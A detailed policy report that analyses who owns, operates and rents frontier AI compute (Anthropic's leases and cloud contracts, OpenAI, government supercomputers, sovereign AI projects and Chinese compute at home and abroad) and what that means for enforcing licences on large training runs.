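Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the October prospectus and got $782 billion to $807 billion. The table groups its figures by type of contract.

| Type of contract | Partners and amounts | Share of total | Who controls the machines | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment leases | Broadcom, $161.2 billion | 20–21% | Probably Anthropic | Only after a default |
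| Cloud services from hyperscalers | Google, $114.5 billion; Amazon, $110.0 billion; Microsoft, $44.9 billion | 33–34% | The supplier | Only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the contract |
| Other cloud services | SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion; Nscale, up to $44.6 billion; Lambda, $41.3 billion | 26% | The supplier | SpaceX, on 90 days' notice from early 2027; the others, in limited cases |
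| TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Google and other providers, $125–150 billion | 16–19% | Not yet clear | Not stated |
| Hardware supply | AMD, over $20 billion | 2–3% | Not yet clear | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

By value, about three-fifths of these contracts are ordinary cloud services and about a fifth are direct leases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that the amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The Amazon contract runs until 2036, so Anthropic will almost certainly remain a large cloud customer until then, but the minimums don't commit it to train its models on these companies' clouds.

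Press reports give two figures for the leases. Forlini puts the five-year rent at $125.2 billion, not $161.2 billion. TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) ties the lower figure to TPU capacity that starts in 2027, so it probably leaves out the first batch, which began to arrive in 2026. The rent reported for that batch accounts for the whole difference:

$$\$125.2 \text{ billion} + 5 \times \$7.2 \text{ billion} = \$161.2 \text{ billion}$$

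No published account makes this connection, but the cost per gigawatt supports it. The Financial Times reports that the later leases cover about 3.5 gigawatts. At $125.2 billion over five years, they cost $7.15 billion per gigawatt per year, almost the same as the first batch.

The direct leases' one-fifth share also depends on which contracts the total includes. The 2 November amendment listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases and raised Google's part to $121.3 billion. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These totals exclude $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That category evidently includes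 the AMD deal and the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031.

Without those two rows, the named deals total about $644 billion, using the higher figure for Google. That leaves roughly $250 billion of the $895.4 billion unexplained. Much of it is probably for Anthropic Direct's buildings and power, since those contracts run the longest and the commitments extend to 2045. Broadcom's leases alone put Anthropic Direct's share of the $895.4 billion at 18%, and adding the whole unexplained sum would raise it to 46%. The share could be higher still if Anthropic's total leaves out the SpaceX payments it can cancel.

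### Why contract value is not capacity

The price of capacity varies widely across these contracts. The Broadcom leases cost about $7 billion per gigawatt per year but cover only the equipment. The investment bank Evercore ISI estimates that SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic, which includes the building and electricity, costs about $30 billion per gigawatt per year. 22V Research (2026) puts the recent Nscale and Lambda deals at about $16 billion per gigawatt per year.

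Dividing each contract's value by its yearly price per gigawatt gives a rough measure of capacity in gigawatt-years. One gigawatt-year is 1 gigawatt used for one year.

| Contract | Value | Price per gigawatt-year | Gigawatt-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom leases | $161.2 billion | $7.2 billion | 22 |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | $30 billion | 4 |
| Nscale and Lambda | $85.9 billion | $16 billion | 5 |

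Broadcom's leases account for 44% of the money in these three rows but about 70% of the capacity. The prices are outside estimates, and SpaceX may charge a different rate for the capacity Anthropic added later. Still, the error would have to be very large to close the more than fivefold gap between Broadcom and SpaceX.

Buildings account for only a small part of the price gap. 22V Research estimates that a "powered shell", a building with a power supply but no computers, costs about $2 billion per gigawatt per year. Adding that to the Broadcom lease gives about $9 billion, not counting any charge for running the site. The rest of SpaceX's price reflects the shortage of chips in 2026, the short contract and SpaceX's profit.

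Contract value is also a poor guide to when capacity arrives. Anthropic's total capacity is on course to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information. The first TPU lease covers about 1 gigawatt, which was still arriving in late 2026, so direct leases made up less than a fifth of Anthropic's capacity then. If all 4.5 gigawatts of directly leased capacity are running in 2028, they will make up at most 30% of that year's total.

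The share could rise further. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank for the share sale, expects Anthropic to begin cutting the capacity it rents from SpaceX in the second half of 2027, according to an investor cited by the Financial Times. 22V Research expects Broadcom chips to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. But some of those could be TPUs in Google's cloud, so the 70% is not a forecast for Anthropic Direct.

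Even a modest share of directly leased compute would be enough for very large training runs. The Financial Times puts the first batch at about 875,000 TPUs, which equal about 2.0 million H100e if they are all TPUv7s. Epoch AI's earlier conversion of 1 gigawatt into 600,000 TPUv7s gives 1.4 million H100e. Both figures exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025.

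River Bend, a site in Louisiana that will open in 2027, has about 245 megawatts for Anthropic. At the lower conversion rate, that is about 343,000 H100e. With 16-bit arithmetic and 34% utilisation, a 90-day run there would reach

$$343{,}000 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.34 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 9 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run with a published figure. One of the sites in Anthropic Direct could therefore host a run far above the thresholds governments have used so far, even if Anthropic still rents most of its compute. Anthropic has not said it will train there. When it signed its Amazon contract in April 2026, it called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads".

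### OpenAI's path away from a single cloud

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, so for several years one outside company could have checked every large run. In January 2025 the two companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft match any rival offer of new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By then OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave, and in November it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

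Under these contracts, OpenAI still rents cloud capacity, but from more suppliers. That makes a licence harder to enforce in one respect, because if one supplier turns OpenAI away, another may have room. Each supplier also sees only its own part of OpenAI's compute.

Stargate is harder to classify. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 as a new company that would spend $500 billion on data centers, with the Japanese investor SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX expected to share the costs, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. This suggested that OpenAI would control the data centers, but at the main site in Abilene, Oracle supplies its hardware to OpenAI as a cloud service. A rule based on who operates the data center would therefore treat Abilene much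 like a Microsoft data center, and Oracle would do the checking.

OpenAI is also acquiring its own chips. It has designed one with Broadcom and planned to start using it in late 2026. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint and based on one unnamed source, OpenAI also intends to buy TPUs from Google, though the terms were not final. Broadcom and its financial partners say the structure behind Anthropic's first lease could support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for several developers, including OpenAI.

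OpenAI could own its chips and still depend on an outside operator. If Microsoft or Oracle installed the chips in its own data center and ran the network, that company could disconnect them. To operate the chips itself, OpenAI would need its own site or a lease like Anthropic's.

Shapero reports in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* that in November 2026 OpenAI published commitments on electricity, water and public consultation for "the campuses we own and operate". The phrase comes from a promise to local residents and doesn't establish how many campuses OpenAI owns, whether any of them is running, or who will own the chips inside. 22V Research says OpenAI is pursuing strategies similar to Anthropic's direct leases of powered buildings.

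| OpenAI's arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Outside operator |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud | Running | Microsoft |
| Oracle's cloud at Abilene | Running, with more Stargate sites planned | Oracle |
| CoreWeave's and Amazon's clouds | Under contract since 2025 | CoreWeave, Amazon |
| Chips designed with Broadcom | Due to start in late 2026 | Depends on the site |
| TPUs bought from Google | Reported intention, terms not final | Depends on the site |
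| Campuses that OpenAI owns and operates | Announced | Probably none |

OpenAI is further from direct control than Anthropic, which has signed leases and already has a facility open. But OpenAI's plan, if taken literally, would give it more direct control than Anthropic has, because at least one other company is present at an Anthropic Direct site.

### Who would be the operator in law

The companies use "operate" in different ways. Theseus will operate data centers that Anthropic fills with machines it leases, while OpenAI says it will own and operate its campuses. If a licensing law put duties on "the operator" without defining the word, each company could choose the reading that suited it.

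Direct control could mean owning the hardware, scheduling it (choosing which job runs on which machine), or controlling access to it. The table applies each definition to three cases.

| The operator is whoever | Anthropic on Amazon's cloud | Anthropic Direct | A campus OpenAI owns and operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the hardware | Amazon | AI XPV Platform | OpenAI or a leasing company |
| Schedules the work | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
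| Can grant or cut off access | Amazon | Anthropic or Fluidstack | OpenAI |

Scheduling is the least useful of these for a licence check. Anthropic already has software that spreads its work across several suppliers' chips, and it decides most of what runs on the machines Amazon assigns to it. If the law treated whoever schedules the work as the operator, Anthropic would count as the operator of machines in Amazon's data centers, and the law would lose an outside check.

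US accounting rules for leases use a similar idea. A contract contains a lease if the customer has the right to direct how, and for what purpose, a particular asset is used, and receives nearly all the benefit from it. A regulator could borrow this test, which companies already have to apply. But under the test, a cloud contract for dedicated machines can count as a lease even when the cloud company can still disconnect them. The $321.4 billion of unstarted leases in Anthropic's accounts therefore doesn't measure compute without an outside operator.

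For an operator-based regime, control of access is the closest test of who the operator is. For Anthropic Direct, that depends on unpublished details of Fluidstack's services. Fluidstack is the operator if its staff manage the network and the accounts that give access to the servers, but Anthropic is the operator if they only maintain the building and replace parts.

Even with full control of access, Fluidstack would be in a weaker position than Amazon, which can rent the same machines to someone else after refusing Anthropic. Fluidstack couldn't do that because the racks are leased to Anthropic, and it would still owe rent on a building whose only customer had stopped paying.

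Ownership is the easiest of the three to prove, because there is a bill of sale, but using it would put the duty on a company that exists to hold racks and debt. Ownership could also change while operations at the site stay the same. If Anthropic pays its $95 at the end of the first lease, it will legally become its own operator, though the same people will still run the same machines.

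## Government supercomputers and sovereign AI

No government is publicly known to own as much AI compute as any of the five frontier developers. El Capitan, the supercomputer that serves the US nuclear weapons programme, has about 7% of the computing power that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had at the end of 2025. But several public supercomputers could handle a training run large enough to interest a regulator, and in some cases the government that owns the machine would also license the run.

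### Public machines in late 2026

The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, is a poor guide to AI compute because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientific simulations need. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), although it has only general-purpose processors and no AI chips. Lux, a new AI machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ranks only 14th. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine came fourth in June on a test that allows lower precision.

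Converting chips into H100e gives a better comparison. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 of AMD's MI300A chips in El Capitan. AMD rates each at about 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations per second, almost the same as an H100:

$$44{,}544 \times \frac{1{,}961}{1{,}979} \approx 44{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives Lux's peak 8-bit speed as 20 exaflops (20 billion billion operations per second), which equals about 10,000 H100e. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculates from the published speeds that Lux has about 4,030 chips.

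| Machine | Chips | H100e | Compared with SpaceXAI's 615,000 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, US | 63,744 Intel Max | about 54,000 | 9% | Running |
| El Capitan, US | 44,544 AMD MI300A | about 44,000 | 7% | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 | 4% | Running |
| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,000 Nvidia GH200 | about 10,000 | 2% | Running |
| Lux, US | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | about 10,000 | 2% | Running |
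| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | about 6,000 | 1% | Running |
| Isambard-AI, UK | about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 | about 5,400 | 1% | Running |
| Fugaku, Japan | Fujitsu processors, no AI chips | about 2,000 | under 1% | Running |
| Equinox, US | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 25,000 | 4% | No confirmation that it is running |
| Solstice, US | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 253,000 | 41% | Planned |
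| Discovery, US | AMD MI430X, number not published | unknown | unknown | Expected in 2028 |

Some rows in the table are more reliable than others. Each GH200 counts as one H100 because it contains one GPU of the same generation with the same peak 8-bit speed. The Alps figure is JUPITER's chip count scaled by the ratio of the two machines' TOP500 scores. The Fugaku figure rests on the assumption that the machine's speed doubles each time the number of bits per value is halved. Aurora ranks first only on Intel's peak figures, and it reaches little more than half of El Capitan's speed in the TOP500 benchmark.

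The eight running machines add up to about 156,000 H100e, a quarter of SpaceXAI's fleet. This comparison understates the gap, because SpaceXAI's figure is almost a year older than the list of machines. By November 2026, the two largest company sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, had a combined 2.1 million H100e, according to IT Pro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

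Solstice would narrow the gap if it is built. In October 2025 the Department of Energy promised 100,000 Blackwell chips for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox, both at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but Argonne's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as "being planned".

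It is also unclear who is paying for Solstice and where it will be built, according to Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large supercomputers. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how to build, run and finance a center with 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as its main partner. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money. The planned center matches Solstice in chip count and supplier, so it may be the same project in a new form, but Argonne has not published enough to confirm this.

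Announcements of public machines can also make them look much larger than they are. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports that the companies behind Solstice and Equinox claimed 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for the pair. Dividing that by the speed of an H100 gives 1.1 million H100e, but the pair's 110,000 Blackwell chips come to only about 280,000. The fourfold difference would make sense if the claim assumes 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and a technique for skipping zeros, which doubles it again.

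Governments have ordered other large machines. Discovery, at Oak Ridge, is expected in 2028, according to TechInformed. According to NVIDIA (2026), Germany's Blue Lion is due in 2027, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California will get Doudna. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes the US nuclear security agency's plans for two machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision.

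The contract for LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer, is worth €387 million, according to *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX roughly that amount every eleven days, although the European contract buys a machine that will last for years.

### Whether a public machine could train a frontier model

El Capitan could have trained the leading model of 2023. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 34% utilisation used earlier, a 90-day run on the whole machine would reach

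$$44{,}000 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.34 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

In 90 days, El Capitan could perform more than five times the computation Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. That is slightly above the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order but less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4, which El Capitan would take about 13 months to match. Over 90 days, JUPITER could reach about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Solstice could reach 6.6 × 10²⁶ if its chips are as fast as GB200s.

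Developers now train on clusters much larger than El Capitan. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene. At the GB200 rate, that is over 250,000 H100e, nearly six times El Capitan. Solstice would be about the same size as the Abilene cluster, but OpenAI also has other compute for the experiments before a final run.

A public supercomputer rarely runs one job for three months, because its operator divides the time among many research groups. Training a large language model on El Capitan would require stopping most of its weapons simulations.

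The models that researchers have trained on public machines are correspondingly small. Their developers usually publish the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A standard approximation then gives the size of the run:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

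| Model | Public machine | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku, Japan | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10²³ |
| Apertus | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025, took about a third as much compute as GPT-4 and about an eightieth as much as Grok 4. Its developers used up to 4,096 of Alps's chips at a time, well under half the total. Much of the AI work on public machines is not aimed at general-purpose models. One of the first projects on Lux, for example, produces specialised models for designing materials.

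### Owned, funded and sponsored compute

The term "sovereign AI" covers three kinds of government involvement. A government can own the machine, as the United States owns El Capitan. It can pay for a machine that another institution runs, as Britain did with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Or it can sponsor a company's project with land, permits, loans or diplomatic help.

Sovereign AI made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. This figure doesn't separate government-owned projects from company-owned ones, and Epoch AI thinks companies own most of the projects. It leaves out American public supercomputers. El Capitan and Lux would be missing anyway because they use AMD chips.

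Three of the best-known projects show how little direct involvement a sponsoring government can have with the machines. The table lists the roles given in the announced plans.

| Project | Owner | Operator | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Public-private consortia, different at each site | The consortium or its contractor | European companies and researchers |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 builds the site; ownership of the chips is unclear | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
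| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain, which the state's Public Investment Fund controls | Humain, at least for its own fleet | Humain and outside developers such as xAI |

*China Reclaims Global Supercomputing Crown With LineShine Debut* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the EU has announced €20 billion for the gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 AI processors. Europe's leading AI facilities have at most 25,000. If the new processors are as fast as GB200s, one gigafactory would have over 250,000 H100e, about as much as Solstice. Public money would not make the EU the operator, so a gigafactory could check its customers' licences much as a cloud company would. These checks would be weak if the consortium running a gigafactory included an AI developer and trained that developer's models.

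Stargate UAE counts as sovereign mostly because the Emirati government wants it. The partners announced it in May 2025 as a planned 1-gigawatt cluster that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. A gigawatt of GB200s equals about 1.2 million H100e, nearly eight times the total for the running public machines in the table. A licence check there would depend on how OpenAI and Oracle divide the operation. If Oracle controls access, the site resembles Abilene, but if OpenAI does, it is in-house compute in another country.

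Humain is closer to state ownership. Nvidia's first planned delivery to it was 18,000 GB300 chips, which would come to about 45,000 H100e at the GB200 rate, roughly the size of El Capitan. Humain also develops its own Arabic language models, and when it trains them on its own machines, a single state-controlled company is owner, operator and developer. It could act as an independent check on outside developers that rent its machines, provided that it keeps control of access. In November 2025 xAI and Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, but Humain also agreed to invest in xAI, so it would not be entirely independent of that developer.

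AMD and the Department of Energy share the cost of Lux, which the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates on the department's behalf. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight chips) go to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme of AI for science. The other half are for AMD and paying partners. The partners can run jobs on anything from a single node to nearly the whole machine.

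The reserved half could supply about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year at 34% utilisation, twice the estimate for GPT-4, so a private developer could do a fairly large training run on a government machine. The laboratory operating the machine would then be acting as a cloud provider, and it would have less commercial reason than Amazon or SpaceX to overlook a missing licence.

### When the state is the operator

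If a government laboratory trains a model on a government supercomputer, the body that could refuse the training run and the body that issues the licence may answer to the same ministers.

The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore, but a separate company manages it under contract. That company could legally count as the operator and have its own duty to check licences. But it depends on the department for its contract, so a rule that only required two legal entities would count the company as an outside check even though it is hardly independent. The same problem arose with Crux AI and Google.

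Europe has a milder version of the problem. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission also represents the EU as a member of EuroHPC, the public body behind JUPITER and LUMI-AI. JUPITER could pass that threshold in about two weeks. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates the machine day to day and could report such a training run, but only to one of its own funders. The French government owns LUMI-AI's main supplier, Bull, which it has renationalised.

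Nuclear safety offers a precedent for overseeing government training runs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, but the Department of Energy regulates safety at most of its own nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine the department's defense nuclear facilities. The board can inspect a site and publish recommendations, but it cannot order the department to follow them. A similar board for training runs would give outsiders some knowledge of them, but nobody outside the government would gain the power to stop one.

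Governments also train models on compute owned by companies. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model on Amazon's cloud. In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium* (Wilkinson, 2026). In these cases, an outside operator could ask for a licence. But an American cloud company that refused the US government would be refusing its own regulator and often a large customer.

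### Defense exemptions and classified machines

Even a well-designed check would not apply if the law exempted defense. The EU's AI Act already excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Governments have a practical reason for such exemptions, because a licence application could reveal what a weapons laboratory is working on. But a secret model could be stolen or behave unexpectedly just as a commercial one could, and fewer people would be able to notice.

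El Capitan would probably fall under such an exemption. According to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*, it sits in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility and mainly runs classified work, while a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, handles unclassified research. An exemption could apply to the machine, the agency or the purpose of the run. Exempting the machine would be easiest to administer, but it would also cover any civilian model later trained there.

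El Capitan's size is public even though most of its work is secret. Other classified machines may not appear on any public list, and the TOP500 includes only systems whose performance someone has measured and chosen to submit. A government may therefore own more AI compute than the table shows.

Chip sales put a loose limit on how much hidden compute governments could have. Epoch AI's count of chips by owner leaves about 3.2 million H100e for "everyone else" at the end of 2025. A hidden government fleet of ordinary commercial chips would have to fit within that remainder, along with dozens of neoclouds and all the smuggled chips. The limit does not apply to chips that a cloud company owns and runs for an intelligence agency, which Epoch AI would count under the cloud company, or to custom chips that a government commissioned for itself.

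## What Chinese developers own and what they rent abroad

The estimate that 52% of frontier compute was in-house covers only five American companies. An international licensing regime would also have to apply to Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and smaller ones such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. There is little reason to expect these companies to split their compute between owned and rented chips as the American companies do. US export controls bar them from buying the best chips, so they run weaker chips at home, rent better ones in other countries and sometimes use smuggled ones.

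### How much compute is in China

According to Epoch AI's count of owners, Chinese companies had bought about 1 million H100e through official channels by the end of 2025. Nvidia chips make up about 400,000 of that, and most of the rest are Huawei's Ascend chips. The buyers are companies, not the Chinese state, and several of the largest, including Alibaba and ByteDance, are private.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, takes much of its chip sales data from Epoch AI. It adds about 200,000 H100e of chips from nine smaller Chinese designers, as well as the compute that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

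| Source of compute | Median, H100e | Range, H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign chip companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

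The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies. The figure for Chinese chips is less reliable, partly because it is unclear whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speed. A second ChinaTalk author worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

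According to a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million inside China in the first three rows. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals about 0.8 million.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling through 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be about a third of all the compute in China at the median and more than half at the top of the interval.

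Epoch AI estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 141,000 H100e, and a Bloomberg investigation suggests that about 111,000 are missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then reduced the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000 H100e. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000 H100e.

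The export-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but allows for 10% to 80%. Later trade data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* support the view that much smuggling goes undetected. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 is only partly independent of the other, because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Neither shows who ended up with the chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so a Chinese regulator might be able to count them, but their owners would have good reason to hide them from an international inspector.

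### Who controls the machines in China

Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, like Google, divide large fleets between cloud customers and their own models. None of them publishes the split.

One of the few well-measured Chinese sites belongs to Huawei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. It is still enough for a large training run. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 34% utilisation used earlier, 90 days on the whole site would yield

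$$81{,}000 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.34 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Huawei's chips might not reach that utilisation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Some developers do claim large training runs on Chinese hardware. The delivery company Meituan, for example, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

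DeepSeek is the clearest case of a leading Chinese developer that has trained on its own machines. In the technical report for V3, a model released in December 2024, DeepSeek describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s as its own. By the standard approximation, training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Huawei almost certainly trains in-house too, since it has its own chips and data centers. Alibaba and Tencent probably do much of their training on machines they own, but both also have projects in Southeast Asia. ByteDance is harder to classify because it has a large fleet in China and also rents from Oracle. Smaller developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have no comparable fleets and probably rent most of their compute.

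State-owned telecom companies and local governments also supply compute. China's national "East Data, West Computing" program has encouraged companies to build data centers in the western provinces, where land and power are cheaper. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that the country had 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023. Those are counts of sites, and no public source gives the number of AI chips that China Mobile, China Telecom or the local governments own.

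When a developer rents compute from a state telecom company, that company is an outside operator that could check a licence. But the company and the licensing authority would both answer to the Chinese government, much as a US national laboratory and a US regulator answer to the same administration.

### Renting in other countries

ChinaTalk calls its estimate of remote compute "the mother of all uncertainties". To produce it, ChinaTalk assigns each known project abroad a range of possible sizes and adds an allowance for undiscovered projects. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle provides to ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say.

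If the other rows in the table stay at their medians, the range for remote compute corresponds to 25% to 50% of China's total. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that the share would be about 24% at the end of the year, with three-quarters of the remote compute in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The institute forecast 31% by the end of 2027, but the United States tightened its rules a month after the forecast.

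Compute abroad can be in-house or rented. Alibaba's cloud division has six data centers in Malaysia, and any machines there that Alibaba controls and uses for its own models are in-house. If ByteDance rents Oracle's machines in Johor, Oracle, an American company, can see the account and close it.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use remote compute for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign site. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training. The objection seems right, because the chips in a run have to exchange results quickly with one another, not with the engineers who started it. The reader thought that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) also treats training as a main reason Chinese companies rent in Southeast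 Asia. A licensing regime should therefore assume that some large Chinese runs take place outside China.

### How export controls move compute abroad and back

The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and the US government restricted those too, in October 2023 and April 2025. But Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were no longer allowed to buy, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

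BIS reversed its position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already had them must obtain a licence within 90 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

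"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In H100s, the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 760$$

A cluster of that size draws about 1.1 megawatts and could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days on the earlier assumptions, so the rule covers any site large enough for a frontier training run. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also does not stop Chinese companies from leasing data centers inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

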